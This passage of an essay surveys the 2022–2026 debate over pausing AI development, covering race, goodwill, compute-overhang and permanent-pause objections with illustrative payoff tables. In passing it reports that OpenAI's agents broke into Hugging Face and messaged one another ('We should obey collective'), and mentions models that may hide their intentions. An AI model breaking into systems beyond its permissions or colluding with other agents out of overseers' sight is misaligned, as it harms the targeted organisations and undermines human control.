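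Coxon's resignation is weaker evidence of misconduct than the publicity suggested. A commentary in Fortune (2026) pointed out that he had produced no emails or examples of leaders ignoring warning signs, and had proposed no legislation. The AI researcher Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, argued that Coxon had feared AGI long before he joined the labs, rather than discovering the danger at work. Goertzel accepted that the fear seemed heartfelt, though, and media accounts said Coxon left two months before his shares vested. His main accusation also didn't need leaked documents, because Pachocki and Hubinger had conceded so much in public.

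Lobbying is another reason for distrust. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, said tech companies had a long history of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Axios reported that his example was OpenAI's attempts in Massachusetts and other states to block or weaken proposed rules requiring independent audits. A company can have good reasons to oppose a particular bill, but outside audits are the obvious remedy for companies judging their own safety, and the 2023 letter had asked for them.

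OpenAI responded that it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require, including a formal policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, told Axios that he wanted such a policy and that its absence was "the big issue". OpenAI still had no such policy a month after its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

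## 2022 to 2026: objections to a pause from effective altruism and AI safety

Many opponents of a pause share Vaughan's fear that AI could end the world, but they think stopping development, or pressuring the labs to stop, could make that outcome more likely.

### Losing the race and the labs' goodwill

Scott Alexander made an early version of this case in *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* in August 2022, three weeks before Vaughan's thread about the community's change of mood. The title refers to an imagined community in which oil companies and Greenpeace are happy members together, which is roughly how he saw AI safety researchers and the companies building AI. He knew this looked odd, but he argued for keeping the alliance.

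Alexander thought a campaign to shame AI companies would do the most damage to those that could be shamed, which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they slowed down, companies that cared less about safety, like Facebook, would take the lead. He illustrated the choice with hypothetical dates, in which either OpenAI builds superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook does in 2044. Regulation could slow every American company, but then China might build it in 2048. He admitted that a lot depends on the dates. If the real choice were between 2030 and 2060, alignment research might advance so far in the extra thirty years that even sceptics would pay attention to it.

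He also worried about losing goodwill. The companies funded safety teams and gave them access to the latest models, and most AI researchers outside the companies were neutral or friendly toward safety work. If the movement openly attacked the companies, it could lose both this access and future recruits.

The race objection applies to any pause that leaves out a serious competitor, and it gets stronger as the pause gets longer, since a six-month pause can reduce a leader's lead by at most about six months. The goodwill objection is to campaigning for a pause, so it applies as much to Vaughan's threads as to a proposed treaty, regardless of the pause's length.

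Vaughan does not seem to have replied to Alexander or to later critics. But he had already made half of Alexander's point in 2022, when he argued that one lab holding back does little unless it can also stop the others.

Katja Grace answered Alexander that December in her AI Impacts essay. She thought people in AI safety were applying a double standard because they had spent years trying to design a superintelligence of perfect goodness, yet dismissed coordinating a slowdown as too ambitious. She also pointed out that societies often hold back valuable technologies. By her account, the US drug regulator banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide.

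Her reply to the race objection uses a simple game. Two players each decide whether to build a weapon. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. This is an ordinary arms race, and building is always the better choice. Grace then supposes that if anybody builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster that costs each player ten units. The expected payoffs to one player become:

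| | The rival holds back | The rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0 | −10 |
| **Build** | −1 | −6 |

The best move is now to copy the rival. With the other numbers unchanged, building is better whatever the rival does if the chance of disaster is below 45%, and worse whatever the rival does if it is above 90%. Grace made up the payoffs, and she concludes only that it is far from obvious that AI developers are in an arms race.

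The game also gives Alexander some support, because a player who is sure that the rival will build should build too, at any risk up to 90%. Grace responds that the player should talk to the rival and remember that safety research can help both sides. In another of her models, a careful developer faces a reckless one, and half of the careful developer's safety work carries over to its rival. With the numbers she chose, the careful developer does best by putting everything into safety, even though it then has no chance of winning. This result depends on the rival using the research, which a reckless developer might not do.

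Grace also disliked the idea that asking for slower progress meant "defecting" against friends. She argued that AI researchers presumably do not want to destroy the world either, and have no right to endanger it. If people fear that the companies will retaliate, she thought they should say so without implying that the campaigners are acting dishonourably. She also thought people outside AI safety could campaign without risking the field's relationships.

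Later events have weakened the goodwill objection. In September 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve AI models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Evidently, years of public criticism had not made the labs' leaders refuse to discuss restraint. But Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time, and the company in front usually has less to lose if everybody slows down.

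### Safety research and compute overhang

In September 2023, six months after the pause letter, the EA Forum held a debate on pausing AI. Alexander, who summarised it, found nobody willing to defend a simple six-month halt. He thought the letter was a compromise between stronger positions, and that people had signed it to support one of those. Some participants wanted a "surgical" pause just before AI became dangerous, lasting no longer than careful developers' lead over less careful ones. Others wanted to stop until governments had built a proper regulator, or to stop altogether. The rest opposed any pause.

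Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who opposed a pause, argued that safety researchers need frontier models to work on. Before GPT-3 was released in 2020, they had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study, so they produced theories, most of which turned out to be of little use. She expected a pause to send them back to this kind of theorizing. She also thought alignment was going well, because developers had learned to turn unruly language models into helpful assistants.

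Other participants doubted that this was real progress. A model might have learned to play a nicer character without acquiring better goals, and the failure of the older theories does not show that the newer methods will succeed. Alexander had asked only a few alignment researchers, but they told him they still had plenty of work to do on GPT-4. Researchers could also keep studying every existing model during a ban on new training runs. Belrose's objection is therefore weak against a short pause but stronger against a long one, since researchers may eventually run out of things to learn from old models.

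Her other worry was that progress would be more sudden after a pause. This is the problem of compute overhang, meaning computing power that builds up unused during a pause and could allow a sudden jump when it ends. As an illustration, suppose that the computing power in the largest training run grows fourfold a year, starting from 1:

| | Start | After one year | After two years | Largest single step |
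|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 1 | 4 | 16 | Fourfold |
| One-year gap, chips keep accumulating | 1 | No new run | 16 | Sixteenfold |
| One-year gap, hardware capped too | 1 | No new run | 4 | Fourfold |

In the second row, developers skip the intermediate model, which might have revealed a problem while it was still small enough to fix. The next step grows quickly with each missed run, reaching 256-fold if developers miss three annual runs in a row.

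David Manheim, who wanted an international system for restricting dangerous models, called this argument a straw man. He agreed that it would be dangerous to stop temporarily and then remove every limit, but said nobody was proposing that. Regulators could let developers resume in small steps, and could restrict chips as well as training. PauseAI's proposal also covers hardware. Belrose replied that she did not expect governments to reach such a broad agreement. Compute overhang is therefore a serious problem for a pause on training alone, especially a long one, but much less of a problem for a pause that also restricts hardware and ends gradually.

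### A pause that never ends

Matthew Barnett feared that a pause might last too long. He thought there was a 10% to 50% chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed end date. Germany's three-month halt to some of its nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011 became part of a permanent phase-out, and a 1958 moratorium on testing nuclear weapons above ground became a treaty five years later. Biologists lifted their 1974 moratorium on some genetic engineering, but Barnett thought a moratorium on AI would be harder to lift, because nobody can prove that a system isn't hiding its intentions.

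He also thought enforcement would have to become more and more intrusive. The price of computation has halved every two or three years since 1945, so even a ban that made hardware about ten times as expensive might delay developers by only a decade. Better algorithms would also reduce the amount of hardware they needed. Eventually governments in every country would have to monitor ordinary computers and stop researchers from sharing ideas. He suspected only a global police state could do this for more than a few decades.

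Holly Elmore told Alexander that she and PauseAI mostly wanted a long pause, to give alignment research and regulation time to work, or to keep people alive if alignment proved impossible. Alexander doubted that a long pause would require a police state. He argued that treaties usually fail because countries don't sign or obey them, and that California has stopped most house-building without a police state. Barnett made the good point in reply that California's housing rules still work if people build houses elsewhere, but a ban on AI fails if a single country allows it.

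Barnett objects mainly to long pauses, but the objection also applies to short ones, since politicians may extend them. The condition for restarting development therefore matters a lot. PauseAI has given two versions of this condition, and the stricter one, that AI be "provably safe", makes a permanent ban much more likely.

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, gives an economic reason why a pause might never end. AI has advanced quickly because investors keep increasing their spending, and markets are easily frightened. A pause would probably bring an AI winter, and restarting would be hard. For wolajacy, never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

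The objection that a pause would destroy the industry by driving away investors is difficult to reconcile with the worry about compute overhang. Chips accumulate during a pause only if somebody keeps paying for them. If investors leave, progress after the pause should be slow, and if they stay, there may be a jump in capabilities but the industry will have survived. A critic can think either outcome is possible, but should not give both objections full weight.

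Much of the 2023 disagreement came from different estimates of how likely a catastrophe was. Belrose put the risk from failed alignment at 1–2%, and the risk of tyranny under an effective global pause at roughly 30–40%. On those estimates, a global pause looks like a very bad idea. Alexander thought there was about a 20% chance that AI would destroy the world, but a chance above 50% that civilisation would collapse or badly decline within a century without AI. One commenter called his evidence for the second figure very thin. Alexander was ultimately willing to consider a surgical pause or one that lasted until regulators were ready.

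### Pauses that stop only the careful

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, was more sympathetic. He said that if everyone shared his views, the world would pause work on more capable models, on the hardware for large training runs and on important new algorithms. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

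He worried that campaigners would ask for this and get something worse. Governments might ban large training runs while hardware and algorithms kept improving, or write rules with so many loopholes that companies could choose whether to comply. People who cared about the risks would then stop working on frontier AI, leaving the work to people who didn't. If the pause ended with no visible disaster, the public might also decide that its supporters had raised a false alarm.

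Karnofsky thought an American moratorium would probably be good if Congress passed it with broad public support and intended it to last until scientists could put limits on the risk, even if it began without international enforcement or limits on chips. But he thought a pause would be bad if it relied on patchily enforced executive orders that the next president would probably cancel. He had little confidence in either judgement. He was more concerned about durability and enforcement than length, though a short pause without a plan is especially likely to fall short on both.

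A commenter replied that people in EA relied too much on formal policy. The commenter argued that if the public came to see building AGI as reckless, stigma could drive away researchers, investors and suppliers without any law. This reply is the closest in the debate to Vaughan's approach of criticising the builders in public. But Alexander's first objection also applies here, because stigma works best on people who care what the critics think.

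### "Pause to do what?"

In August 2026, Axios published part of a letter in which US Senator Bernie Sanders asked Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg to pause AI development and warned that lawmakers would act if they did not (*Sanders calls for AI development pause*, 2026). Sanders returned to the subject on 3 September in *Pause AI Development NOW* (2026), after investigators released messages that OpenAI's agents had sent one another around the time of the Hugging Face break-in, including one that read "We should obey collective."

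Sanders quoted the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on how the agents had organised themselves. Patel responded that pausing immediately would increase the risk of an AI takeover. Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026) quotes him asking, "Pause to do what?" Patel would support a pause just before an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. The pause would be used to make sure that those systems were well monitored, aligned and able to align their successors. He also warned that computing infrastructure would keep accumulating in the meantime.

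Patel's question is worth asking anyone who proposes a pause, because the answer determines what has to stop and when it can restart. But his own plan requires people to recognise the right moment to stop and then do so almost at once.

Grace had already criticised plans like this in a 2026 post, *AI pause the case for ASAP*. She argued that stopping takes time, during which the danger grows, and that nobody should want to try it for the first time when everything depends on it. She also argued that an early pause would put in place the means for later ones and show the public that governments can control technology. In the comments, one reader thought it equally likely that an early pause would make a later one harder, particularly if China caught up or the danger turned out to be small. Another said that going through Covid lockdowns once seemed to have made some people less willing to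 accept them again. A third complained that Grace had not said what "pause now" would mean in practice.

Paul Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board, gave a much more specific answer on Patel's podcast in November. Speaking as a private citizen, he argued that the labs should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. According to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), the reasoning is that China could otherwise steal a superintelligence halfway through an intelligence explosion, and the labs could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) describes the proposal more broadly, as a pause until both security and alignment are ready.

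Security is a useful condition because outside experts can test it, while they may never agree that alignment is ready. A lab that cannot keep its secrets also has little lead to protect, which counts against the race objection.

The delay a pause causes also depends on what it stops. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that delaying a major training run by six weeks while other research continued would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Making developers wait 60 to 90 days before using each improved model for AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two months, and of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians from the group's own model,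 with wide uncertainty, but they weaken the case for short pauses that cover only training.

Some people prefer a slowdown for this reason. *An AI slowdown is better than a pause*, written after the incidents of 2026, proposes spreading the amount of progress made in 2025 over a much longer period, so that people have time to make sense of each advance. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking only for himself, argued more generally in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that safety work takes time, and that the time available still matters even if AI systems end up doing most of the work. Both proposals reflect Vaughan's concern with time but don't require every lab to stop.

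### The race with China

Alexander later became less worried about losing a race. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, he compared AI to electricity. Thomas Edison got rich, but the balance of power did not change, and every developed country now has electricity. The comparison only works if AI is an ordinary technology. If the first superintelligence could disable its rivals, being first would matter enormously.

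According to *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, Scott Alexander has argued that the United States has about ten times as much computing power as China, and that safety regulations add at most 1–2% to the cost of training. This is a good defence of safety tests, but a company that pauses loses all the progress it would have made in the meantime.

Amodei still cited the race as a reason not to stop. In November 2026 he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build AI first. Lifland accepted much of the problem but favored a pause. He thought reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He proposed pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown.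 If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

Some people who disagree about when to pause agree about diplomacy. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project says there is a more than 50% chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind says about 20%. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. Both say the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty will be necessary. Grace argued in 2022 that if fear of China is the only thing stopping the United States from restraining AI, China is in an excellent position to propose that both countries slow down.

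The American and Chinese governments talked about AI in 2026, but on 1 December Lifland still described a slowdown deal as something to negotiate. Until the two governments reach a deal, the race remains a strong objection to a long pause by the United States alone. It is a poor reason not to negotiate, because a government can begin talks and refuse to sign anything until enough other countries agree, as Alexander pointed out in 2023.
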